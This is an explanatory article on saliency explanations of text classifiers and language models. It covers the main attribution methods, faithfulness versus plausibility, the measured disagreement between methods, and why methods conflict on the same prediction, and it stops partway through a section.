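# Saliency explanations of text models: why they contradict each other, what they are for, and how they are scored

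## What a saliency explanation is and what is expected of it

A saliency explanation is a set of scores or highlights on the words of a text, offered as the reason why a language model produced a particular output for that text. The procedure that computes the scores is an attribution method. Often the reader sees only a subset of the words, usually those with the highest scores, and researchers call that subset the rationale. (Strictly speaking the units are tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits its input. In short English examples the difference rarely matters.)

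*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) uses the film review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as an example. A classifier, a model that sorts texts into fixed categories, labels the review positive with a confidence of 0.7. An attribution method might then highlight "like" and "great".

A reader could interpret the two marks in several ways. They might mean that the model relied on these words and would have been less confident without them or, more strongly, that the other six words made no difference. Another reader may notice only that "like" and "great" are the words a person would have chosen, and easily conclude that the model handles reviews sensibly and will get the next one right too, though this doesn't follow from the marks.

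The methods described below date mostly from 2015 to 2017, when the models being explained were small by today's standards and many were classifiers like this one. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes a shift since then towards free-text justifications and step-by-step reasoning. Researchers have also adapted the older methods to models that generate text, typically to explain the probability of the generated answer.

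### Ways of computing the scores

The review is $x$, its words are $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and $f(x)$ is the model's confidence in its predicted label. Each method gives word $i$ a score $a_i$.

The plainest way to find out what a word contributes is to take it out. Leave-one-out, also known as occlusion or erasure, runs the model once on the full review and once more for each missing word:

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

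Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the review without word $i$, so an eight-word review takes nine runs, including one on the full review. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied a version of this to film-review sentences, measuring the change in the model's score for the correct label. Some words got a negative value because removing them raised that score. One was "skip" in "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", which is praise.

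Leave-one-out never removes two words together. If "like" and "great" would each be enough for a positive label, deleting either one changes little and both get scores near zero. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, deletes words in random combinations instead. It records the model's confidence on each damaged copy and then fits a simple weighted sum to those confidences:

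$$\min_{w:\ \|w\|_0\le K}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-w\cdot z'\bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $z$ is a copy of the text with some words missing, $z'$ is the string of ones and zeros that records which words remain, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The fitted coefficients $w_i$ are the scores. At most $K$ of them can be nonzero, because a reader can take in only a limited number of words.

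Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. For a text, a word's score is its average contribution over all combinations $S$ of the other words:

$$a_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all the words, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. An eight-word review has 256 versions to run, and a hundred-word review has more than $10^{30}$, too many for exact computation. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore proposed SHAP, a framework with several approximations. The most general, Kernel SHAP, fits the same kind of regression as LIME, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee justify this choice with a theorem that, among additive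 scores, only Shapley values meet three conditions together: the scores plus a base value equal the model's output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME sets its weights by rule of thumb, and Lundberg and Lee show that the resulting scores can violate the first or third condition.

Another group of methods looks inside the model. A language model turns each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the rate at which the output changes as those numbers change. Writing $x_i$ now for the embedding of word $i$, this rate is the gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f(x)$, and its length serves as the score:

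$$a_i = \bigl\|\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\bigr\|_2$$

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, plotted the size of the gradient for each component of each word's embedding. In "I hate the movie", the large gradients were on "hate", as one would hope. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest of their three networks had large gradients on the second clause, though it classified the sentence as very negative. The same network confidently labelled the second clause positive when given that clause alone, so the words with the large gradients can't have been what made the output negative. Li and colleagues presented the case as a limitation of the technique.

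A common variant multiplies the gradient by the embedding:

$$a_i=\nabla_{x_i}f(x)\cdot x_i$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) distinguish this product from the gradient alone. The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much a change in the word would change the output, while the product measures saliency, which is how much the word actually affected the output. A model can be very sensitive to changes at a position even when the word there contributed almost nothing.

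Both versions break down where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $b$ to the actual input:

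$$a_i=(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{x_i}f\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives $x$ the full credit of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. For text, the baseline can be all-zero embeddings or mask placeholders, and in practice computing the integral takes between 20 and 300 calls to the model.

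Attention weights need no extra computation at all. Attention is a mechanism by which a model blends information from different positions in a text, and the weight on position $i$ is

$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp e_i}{\sum_k \exp e_k}$$

where $e_i$ is a relevance score that the model computes along the way. The weights are positive and sum to one, which makes them look like a ready-made explanation. Whether they are one became a long argument, fought mostly over small classifiers with a single attention layer. Bastings and Filippova come down against. An attention weight describes one step in the middle of the computation, and by then the vector at the position of "great" may already contain information from "acting". They also recount experiments in which a completely different set of weights led to the same prediction.

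All of these methods explain a model that has already been trained. An extract-then-classify model is instead designed to provide its own explanation. One part selects words, and a second part predicts the label from those words alone.

$$z\sim p(z\mid x),\qquad \hat y=f(z\odot x)$$

The string $z$ again consists of ones and zeros, and $z\odot x$ is the review with the zero-marked words blanked out. As *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) explains, the two parts learn together, under a penalty that favours short selections from which the second part can still predict accurately. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), a model of this type picked out the passages of beer reviews that dealt with appearance, smell or palate, with a precision of 80% to 96% depending on the aspect. This design is attractive because the second part receives only the rationale, but it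 is vulnerable to encoding, in which the selection itself reveals the label regardless of the evidence in the selected words.

Which of these methods someone can run depends on what the model's owner exposes. Leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP need only the ability to submit altered texts and read the model's confidence. Gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients need the model's internal derivatives, and attention weights need its internal activations, so an outsider cannot run any of them on a closed model. An outsider could train an extract-then-classify model to do the same job, but it would be a different model with its own basis for each answer. The first three methods are harder to use when a service returns an answer without a confidence, though LIME can still work from a yes or no for each altered text, with a coarser signal.

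### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that earlier papers often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the highlights with human annotators' highlights or by asking people directly. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

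Highlights on "like" and "great" would be plausible for almost any model that labels the film review positive. They would be plausible but wrong for a model that reacted to "acting" because most of the reviews in its training data that mentioned acting happened to be favourable.

Ribeiro and colleagues reported an example of the opposite case, an implausible explanation that seems to reflect the model. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it got 94% of the held-out posts right. LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", leftovers from message headers that nobody would accept as evidence about religion. The model does seem to have learned to use such words, since "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was valuable because it exposed a flaw that could not be seen from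 the accuracy figure.

Jacovi and Goldberg think that showing an explanation helps people do a task better cannot establish that it is faithful, meaning that it matches how the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Human ratings can't establish faithfulness either, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Confusing usefulness with faithfulness matters most when someone acts on the explanation as an account of the model. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive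 but unfaithful explanation.

They don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it departs from what the model did. They ask instead for a measure of how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Sun adds utility as a separate quality, meaning whether an explanation helps its user reach a particular goal. The punctuation system would score well on utility but fail completely on faithfulness.

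### Masking and unfamiliar text

If people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, they can test it with an experiment on the model. The standard experiment is masking, which means deleting the highlighted words or replacing them with a placeholder and seeing how the output changes. In an illustration from Hsia and colleagues, the model's confidence falls from 0.7 to 0.4 when the highlighted words are removed. This drop seems to prove that the model relied on them.

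But without "like" and "great", the review the model received the second time reads "I this movie. The acting is." The rationale on its own reads "like great". A model trained on complete reviews has met few texts like these, if any. They are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning they are unlike the training data, and training didn't settle how the model should respond to them. The drop of 0.3 might come from the missing evidence or from the strangeness of the text, and we can't tell which from the number alone. Sundararajan and colleagues had this problem with images in 2017. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate side effects of altering the input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms.

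A gentler way of removing a word doesn't solve the problem, because "absent" has no single meaning for a text. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list the usual options: swapping the missing word for a fixed reference value, averaging over replacements drawn from some pool, or averaging only over replacements that fit the remaining words. The last option keeps the text natural but brings back evidence that the removal was meant to take out. In "I ___ this movie. The acting is great." the most likely replacements are "like" and "love", so the text still reads as positive. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe the choice of baseline for removed words as an unresolved problem in applying SHAP to language models.

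Masking is used both to compute saliency explanations and to score them, and it can give the model text unlike what it was trained on. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the model's behaviour on text with words removed or masked. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem, because it uses blends of real and baseline embeddings that correspond to no words. A plain gradient and attention weights come from the intact review, so they avoid the problem at this stage. The problem returns when these explanations are scored, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the best-known measures of faithfulness, also rely on deleting words. An extract-then-classify model is less affected because its classifier is trained on selected text from the start.

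### Three doubts

Hsia and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the research community was at an impasse over saliency explanations, and they named three doubts. The first is that the methods contradict each other, so that two of them can mark different words for the same model and the same review. Sarpong and Commey argue that some of this disagreement is inherent, because every method has to assume something about what absence means or what to compare the input with, and different assumptions give different scores. The second doubt is about what the explanations are for. Bastings and Filippova found that papers often didn't say who an explanation was for or what that person should do with it. The unstated user was typically a developer looking for faults in a model, who has little use for plausibility, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues also had in mind a doctor deciding whether to accept a diagnosis.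 The third doubt is whether the highlights help anyone. Ribeiro and colleagues reported early successes, including non-experts who used LIME to pick the classifier that generalised better, but a general benefit remains unproven, and a good faithfulness score doesn't prove it. In work collected in Sun's thesis, highlights that scored high on faithfulness still didn't reliably indicate whether a model had used the documents supplied to it.

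## How far the methods disagree

The first of these three doubts is the easiest to measure. Much of the early evidence came from a dispute over whether attention weights count as an explanation, in which researchers compared them with other attribution methods.

### The dispute over attention

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a model's output, they should correlate with other measures of how much each word matters, and changing them should change the output. They tested both predictions on BiLSTMs, networks that read a text word by word in both directions, followed by a single layer of attention. The tasks were sorting texts into two classes, answering questions about a passage and judging how one sentence relates logically to another. They compared the attention weights with leave-one-out and a form of gradient times input.

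To compare two methods, they ranked all the words of a text by each method's scores and computed Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of words the two rankings put in the same order:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs in the same order, $D$ is the number in opposite orders and $n$ is the number of words. For example, if one method ranks four words of the film review as "great", "like", "acting", "movie", there are six pairs to compare. If a second method swaps the first two words, it disagrees on one pair, and tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If a third method ranks them "great", "movie", "acting", "like", it agrees with the first on the three pairs that include "great" and disagrees on the other three. Tau is then 0, the average for random orderings, even though the first and third methods both rank "great" first. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings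 give −1. Adding 1 to tau and halving the result gives the share of pairs in the same order.

For the BiLSTMs, the average tau between attention and the gradient measure ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and the average between attention and leave-one-out ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On long IMDb film reviews, tau between attention and the gradient measure averaged 0.37, so the two rankings put just over two thirds of word pairs in the same order. That correlation was statistically significant in almost every review, but long texts make even a weak correlation significant. The gradient measure and leave-one-out agreed with each other more than either agreed with attention, with a tau more than 0.2 higher on average.

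The second test used attention alone and checked whether different weights would change the model's output. In one negative film review, the model put much of its attention on "waste", which looks like a sensible reason for the label. Jain and Wallace constructed a different set of weights that emphasised "was", and the output stayed the same. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the output by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace could often find alternative weights that left the output unchanged for other texts, and concluded that standard attention modules do not provide meaningful explanations.

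Their own results limit that conclusion. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average tau between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Attention weights were a much better guide to the input words when the network had not already mixed information between positions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) applied a check that they credit to that reply. They gave every word equal attention and measured how much accuracy the model lost. With a BiLSTM of the same design as Jain and Wallace's, accuracy barely changed. It was 87.4% with equal weights and 87.2% with learned ones on IMDb reviews, and 80.4% against 80.7% on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. It is therefore unsurprising that different weights often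 leave the output unchanged. A model that barely depends on its learned attention weights is a poor test of whether attention can explain anything. However, equal weights reduced the SNLI accuracy of DistilBERT, a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models), from 87.1% to 77.0%.

A drop in accuracy shows that a model uses attention, but not that the attention weights indicate which words mattered. Bastings and Filippova thought people who want to identify those words should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients or leave-one-out.

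### Agreement as a test of validity

In their first test, Jain and Wallace treated agreement with other methods as a sign that an explanation is valid. They acknowledged that gradients and leave-one-out are not enough to interpret a neural network on their own, but defended them as measures whose meaning is at least known. Other researchers then used the same test to argue for improvements to attention. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, give several examples. Mohankumar and colleagues changed how a BiLSTM represents words and offered a higher correlation with Integrated Gradients as evidence that its attention had become more faithful. Abnar and Zuidema supported a new way of combining attention weights by showing that it correlated better with the effect of removing words.

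This only works if the established methods are a dependable standard, which is unlikely if they contradict each other. The 2022 paper, an extended version of the 2021 one, therefore compared the established methods with each other and with attention. It covered LIME, Integrated Gradients and three methods that the attention dispute had not included. DeepLIFT compares a network's internal activity on the actual input with its activity on a reference input, and traces the difference back to the words. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, Grad-SHAP using Integrated Gradients and Deep-SHAP using DeepLIFT.

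Neely and colleagues trained a BiLSTM and a DistilBERT model on each of five datasets. The models label single sentences from film reviews (SST-2) or whole reviews (IMDb) as positive or negative, judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and SNLI), and judge whether two questions are duplicates (Quora Question Pairs). The researchers trained each model three times from different random starting points and explained its predictions on 500 test inputs per dataset. For DistilBERT, which has many layers of attention, they used attention rollout to combine the layers into one score per word.

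The table gives the average tau for some of the pairs on two of the datasets.

| Methods compared | SST-2, BiLSTM | SST-2, DistilBERT | Quora, BiLSTM | Quora, DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
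| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

On SST-2, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT put about 93% of word pairs in the same order for the BiLSTM, but only about 52% for DistilBERT, which is barely better than chance. For DistilBERT on the Quora questions, LIME and DeepLIFT have essentially no relation, with a correlation of 0.003.

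Agreement was also lower on paired texts than on single ones, mainly for the BiLSTM. For DistilBERT it was low on both.

Agreement is highest between methods that share most of their computation, such as Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP. This is weak evidence that either method is right, because a fault in the shared part would appear in both. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate the same quantity, and people often call both SHAP, but their rankings for DistilBERT on SST-2 have a tau of only 0.04. Someone who reports "SHAP values" without naming the approximation therefore omits a choice that can change the ranking almost completely.

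In the 2021 paper, the methods other than attention had an average tau of 0.43 with each other on the BiLSTM, excluding pairs that are related by construction. Attention's average with them was only 0.18, so it seemed to be the outlier, as it had to Jain and Wallace. On DistilBERT, the other methods averaged 0.11 with each other, and attention averaged 0.17 with them. If low agreement were a reason to reject a method on the transformer, it would count more against the other methods than against attention.

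Neely and colleagues similarly rejected the premise that agreement measures quality in 2021. If it did, at most one of their methods could be close to the ideal explanation for DistilBERT, and the rest would be failures. They argued that a ranking of words captures only a small part of what a model does, so several different rankings might be equally faithful summaries of it. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it isn't obvious which should rank higher, and two methods could reasonably choose differently.

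This is a good argument against using agreement as a test, but it doesn't show that the methods work. Agreement would be low if there were many good rankings, but also if most of the methods were bad. Instead of agreement, the 2021 version of the paper recommended diagnostic tests. The 2022 version suggested having people check whether explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, possibly alongside such tests, but this check measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

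### Similar highlights with a tau near zero

In their 2022 paper, Neely and colleagues warn that tau, their measure of agreement, can be low even when explanations look similar. They drew every method's scores for one SST-2 sentence as a heatmap, with stronger colours for more important words. The rows look much alike, and almost all the methods other than Integrated Gradients highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau across the methods for that sentence is 0.01.

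This can happen because tau gives every pair of words the same weight. A 20-word sentence, about the average length for SST, has 190 pairs. Suppose two methods agree on the two most important words and their order, but rank the other 18 at random. They agree on all 37 pairs that include a top word, and the remaining 153 pairs cancel out on average, so tau averages 0.19. If the methods agree only on the most important word, tau averages 0.10. DistilBERT's average of 0.11 could therefore come from methods that usually agree on the most important word but differ on how to rank words that no reader would look at.

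A tau near zero could also mean that the methods disagree about everything. In a second example, the model had to compare "But there are many more who still need our help" with "10,000 people still need our help". Tau was 0.05, slightly higher than in the first example, but this time the heatmaps highlighted different words. A reader can't tell from an average near zero which of these cases is typical.

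Jain and Wallace suggested that comparing only the top few words might reduce the noise, but a suitable number of words depends on the length of the text. Five words make up most of the film review about acting but only a tiny part of a 200-word review. Neely and colleagues considered it difficult to choose a number systematically across models, tasks and datasets, and regarded the results of doing so as mixed.

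### What counts as disagreement in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, at three companies in technology and finance. Twenty-two said they almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the results disagreed.

Almost none of the 25 interviewees compared the raw scores, which 24 of them thought were not directly comparable between methods. They looked at which features ranked highest, usually the top five to ten. A feature is any input to a model, such as a word in a text or a salary in a loan application. Most interviewees also cared about the order of the top features and the sign of each score. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Sixteen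 cared about the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six metrics. Four of them compare the top $k$ features of two explanations, $T_a$ and $T_b$. The simplest is feature agreement:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

The other three add conditions on position and sign. Suppose that for the film review, with $k=4$, one method's top words are "great", "like", "acting" and "movie", all with positive scores. Another method's top words are "great", "like", "movie" and "this", with a negative score for "like" and positive scores for the rest.

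| Metric | Which words count | Words that qualify | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | In both lists | "great", "like", "movie" | 0.75 |
| Rank agreement | In both lists at the same position | "great", "like" | 0.50 |
| Sign agreement | In both lists with the same sign | "great", "movie" | 0.50 |
| Signed rank agreement | In both lists at the same position with the same sign | "great" | 0.25 |

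The remaining two metrics compare how two explanations order a chosen set of features, which can be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which also runs from −1 to 1. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. If there are no ties, it is Kendall's tau on a different scale, and two random rankings score about 0.5.

For text, the experiment used an LSTM (a network that reads word by word, here in one direction) that sorted news sentences from AG News into four topics with 90.7% accuracy. Krishna and colleagues explained its predictions on 7,600 test sentences with LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. They increased the number of samples for LIME and Kernel SHAP until the scores stopped changing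 much, so the results are unlikely to be due to too little sampling.

With $k$ set to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average text, rank agreement and signed rank agreement were below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, so typically at most one of the eleven top words held the same position in both lists. These scores are less bad than they sound. In two random rankings of 44 words, any given word has one chance in 44 of landing in the same place, so rank agreement would be only about 0.02. The highest feature agreement the paper highlights is 0.61, between the plain gradient and gradient times input. This is well above the roughly 0.25 expected by chance, but about four of the eleven words still differ, even though both methods use the same derivatives.

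The gradient-based methods agreed more with each other than with the methods that remove words. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other methods, while Kernel SHAP had only 0.11, although the two methods are closely related.

Rank agreement gives no credit when a word appears in both lists at different positions. Krishna and colleagues also tried a weighted version that gives partial credit in this case. In the example above, "movie" is fourth in one list and third in the other, and the weighted version raises the score from 0.50 to 0.69. With more lenient metrics like this, they found slightly less disagreement on tabular data, but their overall conclusion stayed the same.

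### Larger units and longer outputs

The unit of explanation can affect agreement far more than the choice of metric. Krishna and colleagues also compared explanations of an image classifier. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which disagreed so much on news text, had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored whole regions of an image. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored individual pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001. The methods differ as well as the units, so the units may not explain the whole gap, but a few large regions leave much less room for arbitrary differences in ranking than thousands of pixels do.

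For text, the equivalent of a region might be a sentence. In *Explainable News Summarization*, Aswani and Shetty (2024) combined word scores into sentence scores for two models that summarize news, BART on BBC articles from the XSum dataset and PEGASUS on CNN and Daily Mail articles. They compared attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (which Neely and colleagues call Grad-SHAP) on 500 articles from each collection.

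Which methods agree seems to vary between settings. On XSum, attention had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with DeepLIFT and 0.10 with LIME. Attention was the outlier on Jain and Wallace's BiLSTMs, but here it belonged to the most closely correlated pair, and LIME was the outlier. On the longer CNN and Daily Mail articles, attention's correlation with DeepLIFT fell to 0.38, below its correlation of 0.44 with Gradient SHAP. The model also changed, so article length may not be the only cause.

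Aswani and Shetty describe pairwise rank agreement between 0.56 and 0.66 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles as a general level of consistency. Chance agreement is 0.5, so these figures correspond to a Kendall's tau of roughly 0.12 to 0.32. Most of that range would have counted as weak in the attention dispute.

Aswani and Shetty then tried to reduce the disagreement by grouping the sentences of each article by meaning, having the model summarise each group separately, and explaining those shorter summaries. Feature agreement at $k=4$ rose sharply. For attention and Gradient SHAP on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, it went from 0.33 to 0.67. They take this as evidence that explanations of smaller segments agree better.

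Some of the increase would happen even if the methods were no more alike. Two methods that each choose four sentences at random from a 20-sentence article share a fifth of their choices on average. If they choose four from a group of six, they share two thirds, and if they choose four from four, they share all of them. Rank correlation doesn't have this problem, and it didn't improve; for attention and DeepLIFT on XSum, it fell from 0.64 to 0.43. The evidence that the methods became more alike is therefore weak.

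PEGASUS, the newest model in these comparisons, dates from 2020 and is small beside the language models in use in 2026. The older results give little reason to expect agreement to improve with scale. Agreement was lower on DistilBERT than on the BiLSTM, and in Krishna and colleagues' experiments with tables of data, it was similar or lower for a neural network compared with logistic regression, a much simpler model. But applying these results to large models that write long answers means extrapolating, and the summarisation results already show that the pattern of agreement can change with the task.

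### Choosing between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran a second study to find out what data scientists do when two explanations conflict. It had 25 participants, roughly half from universities and half from companies. Twelve had also taken part in the interviews, so the two studies aren't independent. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a model's predictions about whether a criminal defendant would reoffend. The model used seven features, including age, race and the number of earlier offences, and the researchers picked cases in which the two explanations strongly disagreed.

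In 68% of their answers, participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which one they would rely on, they answered "it depends" in 38% of cases. They chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time when it was one of the conflicting explanations, but gradient times input only 7% of the time.

About a third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as the theory behind it or a more recent publication date. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP are the usual choice for tabular data. These reasons didn't depend on what the two explanations showed, and they don't address which explanation better described this model's prediction.

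Another third of the reasons were that one explanation fitted the participant's intuition better. One participant thought it "unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". That may be true of a sensible model, but the participant needed to find out whether this model was sensible. Someone picking the more intuitive of two explanations for the newsgroup classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined might well have rejected the one that showed it relied on message headers. But a participant in Krishna and colleagues' study remarked that an explanation based entirely on age and race could be a sign of biased data.

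The paper reports that, of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work, 86% (about 12 people) used ad hoc rules or were unsure how to resolve them. Half of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb such as "picking their favorite method". Only two proposed using a metric, such as one for how closely an explanation matches the model. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but nothing in the answers suggests that participants were neglecting an accepted procedure.

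Krishna and colleagues advise first deciding what an explanation is for, then choosing the method that does it best. Aswani and Shetty describe work by Roy and colleagues that instead tries to resolve the conflict by merging the outputs of LIME and SHAP, giving more weight to features on which they agree. Merging saves the user from choosing, but if one explanation is right and the other is wrong, the result is a mixture of both.

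*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanations to the model's training objective, with an adjustable weight, because explanations often disagree when a network is trained for accuracy alone. The paper does not take a position on whether the explanations are true, and treats them as one signal among several for checking a model. This restriction is sensible because the model was trained to produce matching explanations, so a match is not independent confirmation.

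## Why two methods give different answers about one prediction

Two attribution methods can contradict each other even when both work as designed. A toy model can show this. It scores how positive a short review is, from 0 to 1, based on only two words.

| Words the model receives | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 |

These scores are sensible because "bad" by itself is a complaint, while "not bad" is praise. The difficulty is deciding how much of the 0.8 to attribute to "bad".

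Leave-one-out deletes "bad" from the full review. The score falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so "bad" gets +0.4. It is just as reasonable to add "bad" to an empty review, which lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.1, so the word gets −0.4. The Shapley value averages the word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. "Bad" raises the score by 0.4 if added second and lowers it by 0.4 if added first, so its Shapley value is 0.

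| Method | "not" | "bad" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.7 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Shapley value | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Word kept alone | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 |

All three calculations are correct, but they measure different things. An editor deciding whether to cut the word needs the +0.4. The −0.4 is the word's effect without its context, and the 0 is an average of two situations that matches neither. Shapley values have the advantage of adding up to 0.3, the difference between the scores of the full review and the empty one. But readers can easily mistake the zero for a sign that the model ignored "bad".

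Methods that use gradients can disagree in the same way. Take the function $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$ at the point (1, 1). The sum is 2, which is past the cap of 1, so the gradient is 0 for both inputs, as in the one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline gives 0.5 to each input, because the output rises only along the first half of the path. Both results are correct, since the gradient measures sensitivity to small changes at this point, while Integrated Gradients divides the output's rise from 0 to 1 between the inputs. Leave-one-out agrees with the gradient here and gives each input 0, because either input alone reaches the cap.

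### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey trace disagreements like these to five choices that are built into attribution methods, often without the user seeing them.

The value function defines what it means for a word to be absent. The table above assumes that the model reads "not" with nothing after it. Another option is to replace "bad" with other words and average the scores. If half of the replacements scored 0.8, like "bad", and half scored 0.2, like "good", the average would be 0.5, and the leave-one-out credit for "bad" would be 0.3 instead of 0.4. Shapley values can also differ depending on whether the replacements are drawn to fit the remaining words or drawn without regard to them. Sarpong and Commey note that these two approaches match only if the features are independent, and the words of a sentence are not.

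The reference is the input that the actual input is compared against, and changing it can change the explanation. For example, for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0). When the reference is (1, 0), it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs between the reference and the input.

The path is the route from the reference to the input. In the capped sum, a straight line gives 0.5 to each input. A route that raises $x_1$ to 1 before raising $x_2$ gives all the credit to $x_1$, because the output has already reached the cap before $x_2$ changes. Reversing the order gives all the credit to $x_2$.

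The perturbation distribution determines which altered inputs an explanation uses and how much weight each one gets. If LIME weights all four versions of "not bad" equally, its coefficient for "bad" is 0. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the coefficient is about 0.13. The faster the weight drops with each missing word, the closer the coefficient gets to the leave-one-out score of 0.4.

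The conservation rule applies to methods that pass a quantity backwards through the network and keep its total constant. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes back the output itself, so its credits for "not bad" would add up to 0.8. DeepLIFT passes back the difference between that output and the output on a reference input. With the empty review as the reference, its credits would add up to 0.3, so the two methods would have to give different credits to at least one of the two words.

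Sarpong and Commey conclude that the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, and they want papers to report these choices alongside the scores. Readers would then know what a score measures, though not whether that is what they need to know.

### Different neighbourhoods of the same input

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fit eight methods into a single formula. In their account, each method replaces the complicated model $f$ with a simple model $g$ that imitates it near the input $x_0$:

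$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\ \ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

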